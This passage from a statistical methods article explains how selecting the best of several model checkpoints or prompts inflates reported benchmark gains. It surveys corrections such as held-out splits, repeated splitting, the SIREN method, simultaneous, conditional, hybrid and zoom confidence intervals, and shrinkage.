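Researchers can still look at the other checkpoints' test scores after choosing one, as long as they don't then change their choice. *Don't stop me now* (2026) uses these scores to calculate how much accuracy each validation rule lost compared with the best checkpoint on the test set.

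### Splitting one benchmark

A team without separate validation data can split the benchmark at random. If it uses 250 of 500 items to choose a checkpoint and the other 250 to estimate the gain, the interval for the gain extends 3.8 points to each side instead of 2.7. The choice also gets worse because it uses fewer items.

The next table shows both drawbacks for ten checkpoints, one of which is truly one point better than the other nine. All correlations are 0.8, as before.

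| Selection items | Reporting items | Chance of picking the best checkpoint | Interval for the gain extends on each side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 19% | 3.0 points | 95% |
| 250 | 250 | 26% | 3.8 points | 95% |
| 400 | 100 | 31% | 6.1 points | 95% |
| 500 | the same 500 | 35% | 2.7 points | 87% |

When the candidates are this close, there is little reason to use half the benchmark for selection. Using 250 selection items instead of 100 raises the average accuracy of the chosen checkpoint by less than 0.1 points. If the best checkpoint leads by three points, the same change adds about 0.8 points, and an even split makes more sense.

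The result from a single split also depends on chance, because another random division could give a different winner and a different score. Zhang and colleagues saw this on HumanEval+ Mini, a set of programming tasks graded by running the code. With 64 tasks, the single-split estimates averaged within 0.2 points of their reference, but individual estimates missed it by about 4 points. A team should therefore fix the split before it sees any scores, because trying several splits and keeping the one with the most favorable result would reintroduce the selection problem.

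### Averaging over many splits

Repeated splitting reduces this luck. The team divides the items many times, picks a winner on one half each time, measures that winner on the other half and averages the results. If the same checkpoint wins every time, the variance of the average over R even splits is

variance = (s² / n) × (1 + 1/R)

In this formula, n is the number of items in the whole benchmark, and s² is the variance of the item-by-item difference between the checkpoint and its baseline. With 500 items, a correct interval for the gain is ±3.8 points with one split, ±3.0 with five and ±2.8 with ten. As the number of splits grows, the margin approaches ±2.7 points, the same as if all 500 items had been used for reporting. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, going from one split to five narrowed the interval by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by another 4%, matching the formula.

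The splits are not independent, because two random halves of 500 items share about 125 items, and an item that is unusually easy for the new model affects about half of the splits. Using more splits reduces the random variation from how the items are divided, but not from which 500 items the benchmark contains.

An analyst who mistakenly treats ten splits as ten separate measurements gets an interval of about 1.0 point on each side, with coverage of about 49%. With 200 splits, the interval shrinks to 0.2 points on each side and coverage falls to 11%.

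Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, shows when averages over splits are approximately normal. The proof covers any training method whose fitted model converges as the data grow, however slowly. But Fava also shows that the usual normal intervals may have too little coverage when an analyst compares two models, as in measuring a benchmark gain. For that case, Fava develops a different interval that accounts for the dependence between splits.

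Repeated splitting also changes what is being estimated. Different splits can select different checkpoints, so the average estimates the accuracy of the selection procedure when it has only half the items, rather than the accuracy of the checkpoint the team releases. The two hardly differ when the checkpoints are nearly tied, but a buyer of one particular model still needs that model's accuracy.

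The method can also be used to check whether selection inflated a reported result. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the researchers had to choose among eight checkpoints, and the natural basis for the choice was the 100 prompts they also used for evaluation. They made 200 random splits, choosing a checkpoint on 50 prompts and measuring its success rate on the other 50. The success rate on the second half was within 0.003 of the rate reported for all 100 prompts, so selection had hardly inflated the reported figure. The check does not show how the result would change with 100 new prompts.

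### How SIREN works

SIREN, the reporting method that Zhang and colleagues propose, combines repeated splits with an interval that allows for their overlap. It begins when a search for good prompts has ended:

1. Freeze the shortlist of K candidates that the search produced. SIREN never adds to it.
2. Take a separate pool of items that the search did not use. Divide it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
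3. Compute each candidate's average score S_k on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights.
4. Compute each candidate's average score on the held-out half, and combine these averages using the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times and average the ten results.
6. Estimate how much each item contributed to the final average, and use those contributions to calculate the interval.

The weights in step 3 come from a formula called softmax:

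weight of candidate k = exp(S_k / τ) / Σ exp(S_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the top-scoring candidate. When τ is near zero, that candidate gets almost all the weight, which amounts to simply selecting it. When τ is high, all candidates get nearly equal weights.

In step 6, an item can affect the result through the held-out scores in some splits and through the weights in others. SIREN adds up both effects over all ten splits to get one number per item. It then subtracts the average from each item's number, multiplies each difference by a random draw from a normal distribution, and adds up the products. The spread of this sum over 2,000 repetitions gives the width of the interval. Because the method resamples items and not splits, overlapping splits are not counted as new evidence. Its intervals were within 1% of the width of those obtained by rerunning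 the whole split procedure on resampled items, which took about 38 times as much computing time.

### Coverage near ties

Zhang and colleagues tested these intervals in simulations where they knew the true values. With 2 to 10 candidates and 100 to 2,000 items, coverage was between 93.9% and 95.9%.

They then compared soft weights with a hard choice between two candidates on 500 items, using five splits and a temperature of 0.1, and judged each method against its own target. Coverage with soft weights stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% at every gap between the candidates' true accuracies. Coverage with a hard choice was 93.6% at an exact tie, fell to 89.8% at a gap of about 4 to 5 points, and recovered at larger gaps.

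The reason lies in step 6. With soft weights, a slight change in one item's score shifts the weights slightly, so the calculation can measure its effect. With a hard choice, a slight change usually does nothing but occasionally switches the winner. The calculation shows no effect and so leaves out the variation that these switches cause. At an exact tie, the switches are harmless because both candidates are equally accurate.

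The 89.8% coverage applies to an interval for an average over several winners, so it is not a reason to avoid hard choices on a single split. If a team splits the test items once, picks the top scorer on one half and reports that checkpoint's accuracy on the other half, the earlier argument applies and coverage is 95% at any gap.

### How much of the reported optimism is luck

The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran two prompt-search programs, random search and DSPy, on eleven open-weight models at four search budgets in each subject, for a total of 176 cases. Each search used 100 items, and they kept 1,251 mathematics items and 1,101 law items for reporting.

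The table gives the average difference between each reported score and a common reference, in points. The last three columns use held-out items.

| Subject and search | Winner's score on all items | Winner on one split | Winners on ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 | +1.5 | +2.3 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
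| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Reporting the winner's score appears to overstate accuracy by 1.0 to 3.1 points, an error SIREN appears to almost eliminate, when the reference is the accuracy of SIREN's own soft rule at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, the rule barely distinguishes good prompts from bad ones. If one prompt scores 30% and another 20%, it gives them weights of 52% and 48%. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights would be 73% and 27%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and a truly good prompt should exceed it.

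For example, for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search at the smallest budget, the winning prompt scored 32.4% and the reference was 21.3%. Across ten splits, the winners averaged 32.3% on items not used to choose them. So almost all of the 11-point gap was a real difference between the best prompt and the rest of the shortlist, and a team that wants accurate answers would deploy the best prompt.

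Comparing the winner's score with the ten-split average measures luck more fairly, since both involve a hard choice. The difference is between 0.7 and 0.9 points in all four rows. Even this may slightly exaggerate the luck, because the ten-split winners were chosen using half as many items and so may have been slightly worse. An overstatement of under a point is still worth correcting on a benchmark with more than 1,000 items, but it is much smaller than 3.1 points.

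The choice of reference also affects the finding that winner-based reports can change which option a team would deploy. For mathematics with random search, the winner's score matched the reference on whether tuning had helped in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN. Many of the mismatches could arise because a nearly random choice from the shortlist was worse than the untuned prompt, even though the best prompt was not.

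Zhang and colleagues address the problem in an appendix, where they compare each method with its own target over all 176 cases.

| Method | Average error, in points | Average size of error, in points | Correct about whether tuning helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on all items | +0.22 | 0.22 | 165 of 176 |
| Winner on one split | −0.66 | 1.28 | 126 of 176 |
| Winners on ten splits | −0.44 | 0.56 | 148 of 176 |
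| SIREN | −0.05 | 0.24 | 165 of 176 |

This comparison favors naive reporting, which does about as well as SIREN by this standard. To find the targets, Zhang and colleagues redrew items from the observed scores and treated each prompt's average over the observed items as its true accuracy. If the winning prompt was lucky on those items, its target includes the same luck, so the luck cancels out. The 0.22 points mostly reflect redraws in which another prompt won, and do not measure how far the winner's accuracy would fall on new questions.

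The clearest evidence against the naive interval comes from a simulation in which all candidates were equally good, so hard and soft rules had the same target. With 50 candidates and 500 items, the naive interval covered that target 49.3% of the time and was too high whenever it missed. Intervals centered on SIREN's estimate covered it about 95% of the time.

SIREN's intervals are therefore valid, but at a temperature of 1 they are for a target that few teams want. A lower temperature would bring the target closer to the top scorer, but the smooth approximation would then require more items. A researcher who wants to estimate the accuracy of the whole search can use nested cross-validation, which holds out one part of the data at a time and reruns the search on the rest. In one law experiment, this took 20 complete searches. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search on fresh development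 items. The difference between the soft rule from one search and the hard choices from repeated searches was −0.47 points, but the interval, from −2.98 to +1.89, was too wide to show that the two targets are interchangeable.

### What spoils a held-out set

All of these methods require that the reporting items had no influence on the model or the choice. Leakage of test questions into the training data breaks that condition. The model may have memorized the answers, and its score will then be too high even if the team had only one checkpoint. Park and colleagues removed exact matches between their training and selection questions, but such a filter would miss paraphrases.

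Related items, such as DROP's questions on a shared passage or MGSM's translations of one problem, can have the same effect when they fall on both sides of a split. If a checkpoint is selected because it happened to do well on a few passages, that luck will also raise its score on reporting items about those passages. If every selection item has a near copy among the reporting items, the split removes none of the overstatement. The team should therefore assign each passage or problem, with all its items, to one side of the split and use a standard error that accounts for this grouping.

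Reuse of the held-out items is harder to prevent, because it is often unintentional. Suppose a team chooses a checkpoint properly, is disappointed by its held-out gain, and starts a new training run. After five runs, the team publishes the best held-out gain, so it has used the held-out items for selection. If the five models are equally good and their gains have a correlation of 0.5, the naive interval's coverage is about 91%, the same as for any other best of five.

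### Reusing test items across releases

This risk is greater for public benchmarks, since developers test release after release on the same questions and learn from each result. In 2015, computer scientists proposed two ways to reduce it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout, which compares the answer to each query on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. The analyst sees only the training answer if the two nearly agree, and otherwise sees the held-out answer with random noise added. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, designed for competitions, publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best, so competitors can't learn from small changes.

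Both methods restrict what people learn from the held-out data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that improve themselves. The agent learns only whether the test accepted each change, and the method divides its permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions, so the guarantee holds however the agent uses the answers. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 sequences. If an evaluator divided a 5% error rate equally among them, an interval would have to be about twice as wide as usual.

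Researchers have found less harm in practice than the theory allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. Models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

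Several explanations are plausible. Models trained for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates than models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews others, including evidence that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit. It also describes a proposal to measure the risk of overfitting by how much information someone who knew the field, but nothing learned from the test set, would need to reconstruct the model. By that measure, picking one of ten checkpoints adds little risk, because a number from one to ten identifies the choice.

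Fregonara and colleagues also trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, trying 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, in each run. For each run, they compared the test scores of the combination that did best on the test set and the combination that did best on validation data. On CIFAR-10, these were the same combination in almost half of the runs. For 20 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs across three of the benchmarks, the average gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of models hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test set. They encourage researchers to report test-set tuning openly.

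The effect looks smaller when compared with variation between runs than when compared with the width of a confidence interval. Variation between runs includes the effects of new data splits and new starting values. An interval for a paired gain leaves out most of that variation, so it can be much narrower. The rankings also held because every model got the same number of attempts. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a system with 50 candidates usually scored higher than an equally good one with three.

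Small test sets are another reason for caution. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, but many language-model benchmarks have a few hundred items or fewer. Developers also get more detailed feedback from modern evaluations. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers benchmarks with several criteria that users can weight freely. The number of items needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches a level proportional to the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder's protection weakens because a model that is not the best overall can still be the best for some set of weights, and each new "best" reveals something about the test. These results concern deliberate attacks and worst cases, and the paper leaves open whether ordinary development would do similar damage.

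## Intervals when the same items choose and report

A team that holds back half of a 500-item benchmark gets a valid interval for the winner's gain, but the interval extends 3.8 points to each side instead of 2.7. Several methods instead use all 500 items both to choose the checkpoint and to measure it, then widen or shift the interval to allow for the choice.

The running example again has ten checkpoints and an outside baseline. The correlation between any two of their scores is 0.8, and the correlation between any two checkpoints' gains is 0.5. Suppose the winner's observed gain is 4 points, with a standard error of 1.39 points. The naive 95% interval then runs from 1.3 to 6.7.

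### Covering every candidate at once

Simultaneous intervals are a set of intervals, one per candidate, built so that with 95% probability every interval contains its target. If all ten do, the chosen checkpoint's interval does too, however the team chose it. The team can even look at all the scores and take the runner-up because it is cheaper to run.

The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the K candidates:

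gain ± z × SE, where 1 − Φ(z) = 0.05 / (2K)

For ten candidates, z is 2.81 and the interval extends 3.9 points to each side. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 4.6 points for 50 and 5.6 for 1,000. Bonferroni intervals are valid no matter how the candidates' errors are related, as long as each interval would be valid on its own.

Intervals for correlated candidates tend to miss together, so dividing the allowed error rate equally among them makes the intervals wider than necessary. An analyst who has the item-level scores can replace z with a critical value c, chosen so that the largest of the ten errors, measured in standard errors and ignoring signs, is below c 95% of the time. To estimate c, the analyst resamples whole items, as in Multiple Comparisons with the Best. For each resample, the analyst subtracts every candidate's original gain from its new one, divides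 by the standard error and records the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these values is the estimate of c. Here c is about 2.72, so the interval extends 3.8 points. That is slightly shorter than the interval from dividing the error rate equally and no shorter than the one from splitting the items in half, though the team can use all 500 items to choose.

Both versions are longer than needed to cover the winner alone. With c = 2.72, coverage is about 97.5% when all ten checkpoints are tied and 99.3% when one is so far ahead that it always wins. With only two equally precise candidates, the naive interval already has 95% coverage on average, so a simultaneous interval is longer than necessary.

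A buyer who only wants to know how bad the model might be can use a lower bound. The 95% lower bound is 2.3 points below the observed gain for one checkpoint fixed in advance, and 3.4 points below for the simultaneous version with ten. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, developed such bounds for prediction models selected on the evaluation data. They correct for the number of models using the largest error, as above, and obtain each bound by bootstrap tilting, which reweights the observed items until the model's performance matches a hypothetical lower value. Their method lets a team take several promising models into the final evaluation instead of committing to one beforehand. In their simulations, this led to better final models, especially when data were scarce.

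### Conditioning on which checkpoint won

A simultaneous interval guarantees its coverage only on average over the possible winners. In the earlier example, checkpoints A and B had true accuracies of 62% and 58%, and the naive interval had 83% coverage when B won. A simultaneous interval for two candidates raises that to about 90%, which is still too low for a customer who receives B.

Conditional intervals have 95% coverage whichever checkpoint wins. They start from the fact that a winner's gain can't have been just anything: it had to be high enough to win. Andrews and colleagues therefore replace the normal distribution with a truncated one, which is a normal distribution with everything below a cutoff removed. When all the gains have the same standard error and the same correlation r, the cutoff is

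L = winner's gain − (lead over the runner-up) / (1 − r)

If the gains are independent, L is the runner-up's gain. If they are correlated, L is lower. Suppose that in the example the runner-up's gain is 3 points, which makes the lead 1 point, and that r is 0.5. If the winner's gain had been 2 points lower, the luck they share would also have lowered the runner-up's gain by 1 point. The two would then have tied at 2 points, so L is 2.

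The interval contains every true gain μ for which the observed gain x would not be an extreme result among winners. For each μ, the analyst calculates the probability of a gain of at least x, given that it is at least L:

P(μ) = [ 1 − Φ((x − μ)/SE) ] / [ 1 − Φ((L − μ)/SE) ]

The interval runs from the μ at which this probability is 2.5% to the μ at which it is 97.5%. With x = 4 and L = 2, a computer search gives −0.05 and 6.7 for these ends. At μ = −0.05, the probability of a gain above 4 is 0.175%, which is 2.5% of the 7.0% probability of a gain above 2. This interval barely includes zero, whereas the naive one started at 1.3.

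If the lead is 3 points instead of 1, the cutoff falls to −2 and removes almost nothing, so the corrected interval is practically the same as the naive one. Andrews and colleagues proved that the two intervals always converge as one candidate becomes certain to win, so a team with a clear winner loses almost no precision by using the correction.

Conditional intervals can be very long when the winner barely leads the runner-up. Suppose the lead is only 0.2 points, or one item out of 500. The cutoff is then 3.6, just below the observed gain of 4. A checkpoint with a very low true gain would rarely exceed 3.6, but when it did, it would usually do so by very little. The observed gain is therefore compatible with very low true gains, and the interval extends 17.8 points below the estimate and 2.2 above it. Small leads are common. When all ten checkpoints have the same true gain, the winner leads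 the runner-up by about 0.5 points on average. Conditional intervals are sometimes so long that their expected length is infinite, which is why Andrews and colleagues report median lengths.

### The hybrid interval

Andrews and colleagues prevent these extreme lengths by combining the two approaches. Their hybrid interval gives up the guarantee for each particular winner and promises 95% coverage only on average. For a 95% interval, it works as follows:

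1. Compute a simultaneous interval with 99.5% coverage. In the example it extends 4.8 points to each side.
2. Repeat the conditional calculation, but also assume that the true gain lies inside the interval from step 1. This cuts off both ends of the normal distribution.
3. Use tail probabilities of 2.26% instead of 2.5%, to make up for the 0.5% of cases in which the assumption in step 2 is false.

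The resulting interval always lies inside the one from step 1, so it can't become extremely long. Its coverage is between 95% and 95.5%. When there is a clear winner, it is slightly longer than the naive interval because of the small amount of error set aside in step 1.

To test the method on realistic data, Andrews and colleagues used a fundraising experiment in which a charity sent each of about 50,000 past donors one of 37 letters. They drew new samples from the observed donations, picked the best letter in each sample and checked whether each interval contained that letter's true average donation. The last column of the table gives the intervals for the winning letter in the actual experiment, which raised $1.52 per recipient.

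| Interval | Coverage in simulations | Median length | Interval for the actual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 92% | $1.88 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Simultaneous | 100% | $3.08 | $0.40 to $2.63 |
| Conditional | 97% | $5.91 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | 97% | $2.56 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

The runner-up raised an average of $1.51, almost the same as the winner's $1.52. This near-tie explains the implausible lower end of the conditional interval. The hybrid interval is much more useful, and it excludes the winner's observed average.

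Even with 37 candidates, the naive interval had 92% coverage, although the winner's average was too high in practically every repetition, typically by $0.61. One likely reason coverage stayed this high is that a few large donations raise both a letter's average and its standard error, so the luckiest letters also get the widest intervals. Right-or-wrong benchmark scores have no such outliers, so the naive interval could do much worse on them. The corrections rely on a normal approximation, which is less accurate for these donations because each letter brought in only about 20 gifts.

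### The zoom correction

Bonferroni widens the interval as much for a candidate far behind as for a close rival. The zoom correction that Zrnic and Fithian propose widens it mainly for close rivals. It considers possible sets of true gains for all the candidates and keeps those that fit the data. A set fits if each observed gain lies within a certain distance of its hypothetical true value. That distance is r or half the candidate's gap to the best candidate, whichever is larger. For a candidate far behind, the distance is so large that the observed gain almost never falls outside it. Such a candidate therefore uses almost none of the permitted 5% error, which leaves more for the close rivals and makes r smaller.

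The interval for the winner contains all its true gains in the sets that fit. If the analyst makes no assumption about correlation, the distance r from the observed gain to the lower end solves

0.05 = Σ S( max{ r, (D_j − r)/3 } )

D_j is the winner's observed lead over candidate j, and S(r) is the probability that a single gain is off by more than r in either direction. The sum includes the winner, whose lead is zero. For the upper end, D_j + r replaces D_j − r, so the interval can be shorter above the estimate than below it.

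In the running example, the zoom correction doesn't improve on the Bonferroni interval. Without information about correlation, it gives exactly that interval whenever the worst candidate is within two Bonferroni margins (7.8 points here) of the winner. The lower end doesn't improve until the gap exceeds 15.6 points. Late checkpoints are rarely that far apart. In the fine-tuning runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the best and worst typically differed by 3.5 points.

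Suppose the team also tested forty early checkpoints that scored about 25 points lower. The Bonferroni interval for 50 candidates extends 4.6 points, but the zoom interval still extends 3.9. Leaderboards have many such weak entries. Zrnic and Fithian applied their method to Chatbot Arena, where they considered the correlations between models too hard to estimate. At the 90% level, it reduced the number of models that might truly have the highest win rate from nine to six, and the number that might have the highest Bradley–Terry score on the site from two to one.

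The hybrid interval does worse here because its first step corrects for every candidate, including those with almost no chance of being selected. Andrews suggested using the zoom correction as that first step, and Zrnic and Fithian expect the combination to outperform the usual hybrid.

### Comparing the widths

The next table shows how many points each interval extends below and above the observed gain, for three sizes of the winner's lead over the runner-up. All ten checkpoints are within 7.8 points of each other.

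| Interval | Lead of 3 points | Lead of 1 point | Lead of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (too little coverage) | 2.7 below, 2.7 above | 2.7 below, 2.7 above | 2.7 below, 2.7 above |
| Bonferroni, or zoom without correlations | 3.9 below, 3.9 above | 3.9 below, 3.9 above | 3.9 below, 3.9 above |
| Simultaneous, using the correlation | 3.8 below, 3.8 above | 3.8 below, 3.8 above | 3.8 below, 3.8 above |
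| Conditional | 2.7 below, 2.7 above | 4.0 below, 2.7 above | 17.8 below, 2.2 above |
| Hybrid | 2.8 below, 2.8 above | 4.0 below, 2.8 above | 4.8 below, 2.3 above |

With a lead of 0.2 points, the hybrid interval is the shortest valid one. With leads of 1 or 3 points, it is almost as short as the conditional interval, and both are shorter than the simultaneous ones. But with a lead of 1 point, the hybrid interval starts at almost exactly zero, while the simultaneous interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 and excludes zero. A team should therefore choose a method before it sees the scores, because computing all the intervals and publishing the one that excludes zero would be another data-driven choice.

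Splitting the items in half gives an interval that extends 3.8 points on each side, whatever the lead, and guarantees coverage for each particular winner. The only method in the table that does the same is the conditional interval, which can be far longer. But a split leaves only 250 items for choosing the winner, and the estimate ignores any information in that half. Andrews and colleagues show how to recover some of that information, and because the best possible intervals of this kind are hard to compute, they also offer simpler ones that still improve on an ordinary split.

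### Correcting the estimate as well as the interval

Simultaneous intervals have the right coverage, but they are still centered on an estimate that selection biases upward. If a team reports a gain of "4 points, plus or minus 3.9", the interval is wide enough to allow for this bias, but the 4 still includes it, and most readers will remember the 4 rather than the interval.

The conditional calculation also gives a corrected estimate, the μ at which P(μ) is 50%. This estimate is median-unbiased, so it is too high half the time and too low half the time. It leaves the gain of 4 unchanged when the lead is 3 points, but reduces it to 3.8 when the lead is 1 point and to 1.0 when the lead is 0.2 points. The hybrid version gives almost the same results here.

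A reduction of 3 points seems large when the average overstatement for ten tied checkpoints is only 1.5. The corrected estimate is very sensitive to the size of the lead, which is partly luck, so removing the bias adds noise. In the fundraising simulations, the median error was +$0.61 for the naive estimate and −$0.18 for both corrected estimates, so the correction made the errors more balanced. But the typical size of the error, ignoring its direction, was slightly larger after correction, at $0.64 to $0.65 compared with $0.61 for the naive estimate.

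Shrinkage, a steadier alternative, moves each candidate's score toward the average of all the candidates, and moves it further when more of their variation is noise. If the ten checkpoints' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise specific to each has a standard deviation of 0.98 points, shrinkage keeps 1²/(1² + 0.98²), or about 51%, of the winner's lead over the average. This lowers the winning score by about 1.1 points on average, which matches the expected overstatement from Hu and Tang's formula.

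Shrinkage is reasonable for a headline figure but risky for an interval. It relies on the true accuracies roughly following a normal distribution, so if one checkpoint is genuinely exceptional, its estimate will be too low. Andrews and colleagues tested shrinkage-based intervals in simulations of a housing program that selects the third of neighborhoods with the best prospects for children. Across the 50 largest US commuting zones, the coverage of these intervals for the selected neighborhoods' average advantage ranged from less than 1% to more than 90%. Naive intervals had coverage close to zero everywhere, and hybrid intervals stayed between 95% and 96%.

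### Why bootstrapping the winner's score fails at ties

When candidates are tied, bootstrapping the selection greatly underestimates how much the winning score is overstated. This method resamples the items, picks the highest scorer each time, and estimates the overstatement as the average amount by which that scorer's resampled score exceeds the original winning score.

The bootstrap uses the observed scores as the true scores. If two checkpoints are truly tied, one will still score higher by chance. The bootstrap then resamples as if that checkpoint were truly better, so it wins too often and the effect of luck is underestimated. If the two scores are independent and equally precise, the winning score is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, but the bootstrap's estimate of this overstatement averages only 0.23 standard errors.

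Adding items doesn't fix this, because the accidental gap between the scores shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. The bootstrap fails because the maximum of two averages has a kink where they are equal. There, the effect of a small change in the data depends on which average is ahead, whereas away from the kink the maximum changes smoothly and the bootstrap works. The resampling method for finding the simultaneous critical value c avoids this problem because it uses only each candidate's deviations from its own score, not the gaps between candidates.

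Drawing smaller resamples, as Xu and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified, can repair the bootstrap in theory. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, however, the correction was sometimes too large and sometimes too small, depending on the size of the resamples, and they found no established theory for choosing that size.

### Using a pretest to decide whether to correct

Since the correction matters only near ties, an analyst might test for a tie first, as Berman and colleagues do in *Valuing Winners*. Their method uses empirical likelihood. For each hypothetical value, it measures how far the weights on the observations must move from equal for the weighted data to fit that value. The interval contains all values for which this measure, called the deviance, is below a cutoff.

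The right cutoff for a 95% interval is 3.84 (1.96²) when two versions of a web page have clearly different results and 4.245 (2.06²) when they are tied. The method divides the observed difference by its standard error, and if this ratio is below a threshold, it treats the versions as tied and uses the higher cutoff. The threshold rises slowly with the sample size, so in large samples the test almost always classifies any fixed difference correctly.

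This has the same structure as the Hausman pretest, and the same theoretical weakness. As Berman and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee is only pointwise: coverage approaches 95% for each fixed difference, but not for all differences at once. The convergence can also be extremely slow. With the threshold they recommend for two versions, √(log log n), the test fails to recognize an exact tie 18% of the time when each version has 500 observations. The threshold doesn't reach 1.96 until n exceeds 10²⁰. (Their simulations use a threshold about 1.6 times as high.)

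With two candidates, though, the pretest does little practical harm. A wrong decision changes only the cutoff, and so the interval's length by about 5%, whereas in the Hausman setting it substitutes a biased estimator. The reported interval always contains the one with the 3.84 cutoff. The formula in *Valuing Winners* gives that shorter interval 93.8% coverage in large samples when the candidates are exactly tied, and higher coverage at the other differences calculated. The pretest therefore can't reduce coverage below 93.8%, compared with 75% in the main Hausman example. An analyst could also skip the pretest and always use 4.245, which would make the interval about 5% longer than necessary when there is a clear winner.

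Using the wrong cutoff reduces coverage more when there are more candidates. For ten tied versions, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 11.8, and using 3.84 instead would reduce coverage to about 45%. The method would seldom make such a large mistake, because it tests each rival against the leader and counts those that pass as tied. In simulations based on a commercial A/B testing platform, with two to ten versions, its coverage stayed close to 95%. But the argument that a wrong decision hardly matters applies only to two candidates.

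The method also has limits unrelated to the pretest. Its theory concerns the true performance of the best candidate, but a buyer gets the selected candidate. It also assumes that different people see each version. Checkpoints that answer the same items violate this assumption, so evaluators would have to adapt the method first.

An analyst can use the data to judge which candidates are close without losing the uniform guarantee. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024, *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Economic Mobility*) first compute simultaneous bounds on the true gaps between all the candidates. They then use the largest critical value that any gaps within those bounds could require. The bounds occasionally miss the true gaps, so the method subtracts the probability of a miss from the permitted 5% error. This method allows for all the gaps the data can't rule out, whereas the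 pretest makes a yes-or-no decision and then proceeds as if it were correct. In simulations, the method's intervals were up to 27% shorter than simultaneous ones.

### Reporting the whole distribution of scores

An average doesn't show how often a model is very slow or gives a very poor answer, which may matter to users. In *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) construct a confidence band for the whole distribution of a model's scores. The band stays valid after any choice made on the same data. If a team reports several models, the guarantee limits the expected share of bands that fail to contain the true distribution. The band's half-width depends only on the number of items, the permitted error, the number of candidate models and the number reported.

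This generality makes the band wider. When a team reports one of ten candidates on 500 items with 5% error, the band extends 9.6 percentage points above and below the observed distribution, compared with 6.1 for a naive band and 8.6 for a band from an even split. By the paper's formula, reusing the data gives a narrower band here only if the split would leave less than about 40% of the items for reporting.

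Farzaneh and Simeone tested their method on 43 ways of running a language model that writes database queries, and kept the 30 with the best average scores. It gave better guarantees than splitting the data, but the splits left only 20% to 40% of the data for reporting. The formula gives a break-even point of about 50% in that experiment, so an even split would have done about as well.

### What each method needs

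| Method | Information needed | Choices it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Number of candidates, and the winner's gain and standard error | Any choice from the list |
| Simultaneous, using the correlation | Every candidate's score on every item | Any choice from the list |
| Conditional and hybrid | All the gains, with their standard errors and correlations | Only the rule in the calculation, here the highest score |
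| Zoom | All the gains and their standard errors | The highest score, with extensions to the top few |
| Adaptive method in *Valuing Winners* | All the observations, from separate samples | The highest score |
| Distribution bands | The chosen models' scores, and the numbers tested and reported | Any choice from the list |

Conditional and hybrid intervals depend most on an accurate account of how the team chose. If the team would have published nothing without a significant gain, the calculation must also include that condition, and Andrews and colleagues show how to add it.

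All these methods also need the true number of candidates, including the ones the team abandoned. A team that tested thirty checkpoints but counts only the ten it kept would report a Bonferroni margin of 3.9 points instead of 4.4. Prompt searches are harder to correct for, because the program writes new prompts after seeing which items the old ones failed. The list of candidates then depends on the same data, and a correction for the prompts it wrote doesn't cover those it would have written from other data. For a search like that, it is safer to compute the interval from items the search didn't use.

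## Writing up a benchmark gain, and checking someone else's

Which confidence intervals a team can use when it reports a gain depends on what data it still has. A team that has scored every checkpoint on every item has no unused items left, and one that saved only the average scores can't estimate how strongly those scores are correlated.

### Choosing the interval

In the table, a fixed target is the same whatever the data show, and a moving target depends on which candidate wins.

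| Target | Unused items? | Candidates scored | Item-level results kept? | Interval to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with two ways to measure it | Either | Two estimators | Yes | The unbiased estimator's, or PPI++ | A pretest can miss a bias that ruins coverage |
| Moving | Either | One, named in advance | Yes | Ordinary paired interval | Luck had no choice to influence |
| Moving | Yes | Any number | Yes, for the unused items | Ordinary paired interval on the unused items | Luck in the choice doesn't carry over to new items |
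| Moving | No | Two, equally precise | Yes | Ordinary paired interval | Average coverage stays at 95% |
| Moving | No | Three or more | Yes | Simultaneous interval using the correlation | It allows any choice from the list |
| Moving | No | Three or more | Only for the winner and baseline | Bonferroni | It needs only the number of candidates and the winner's gain and standard error |
| Moving | No | Unknown, or written by a search | Either | None until the team tests the winner on new items | Corrections need the full list of candidates |

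The row for two candidates applies only if the team would publish whichever one won, even if the newcomer lost to the baseline. With three or more candidates, a team that always releases the highest scorer can use the hybrid interval instead, if it decides to do so before seeing the scores.

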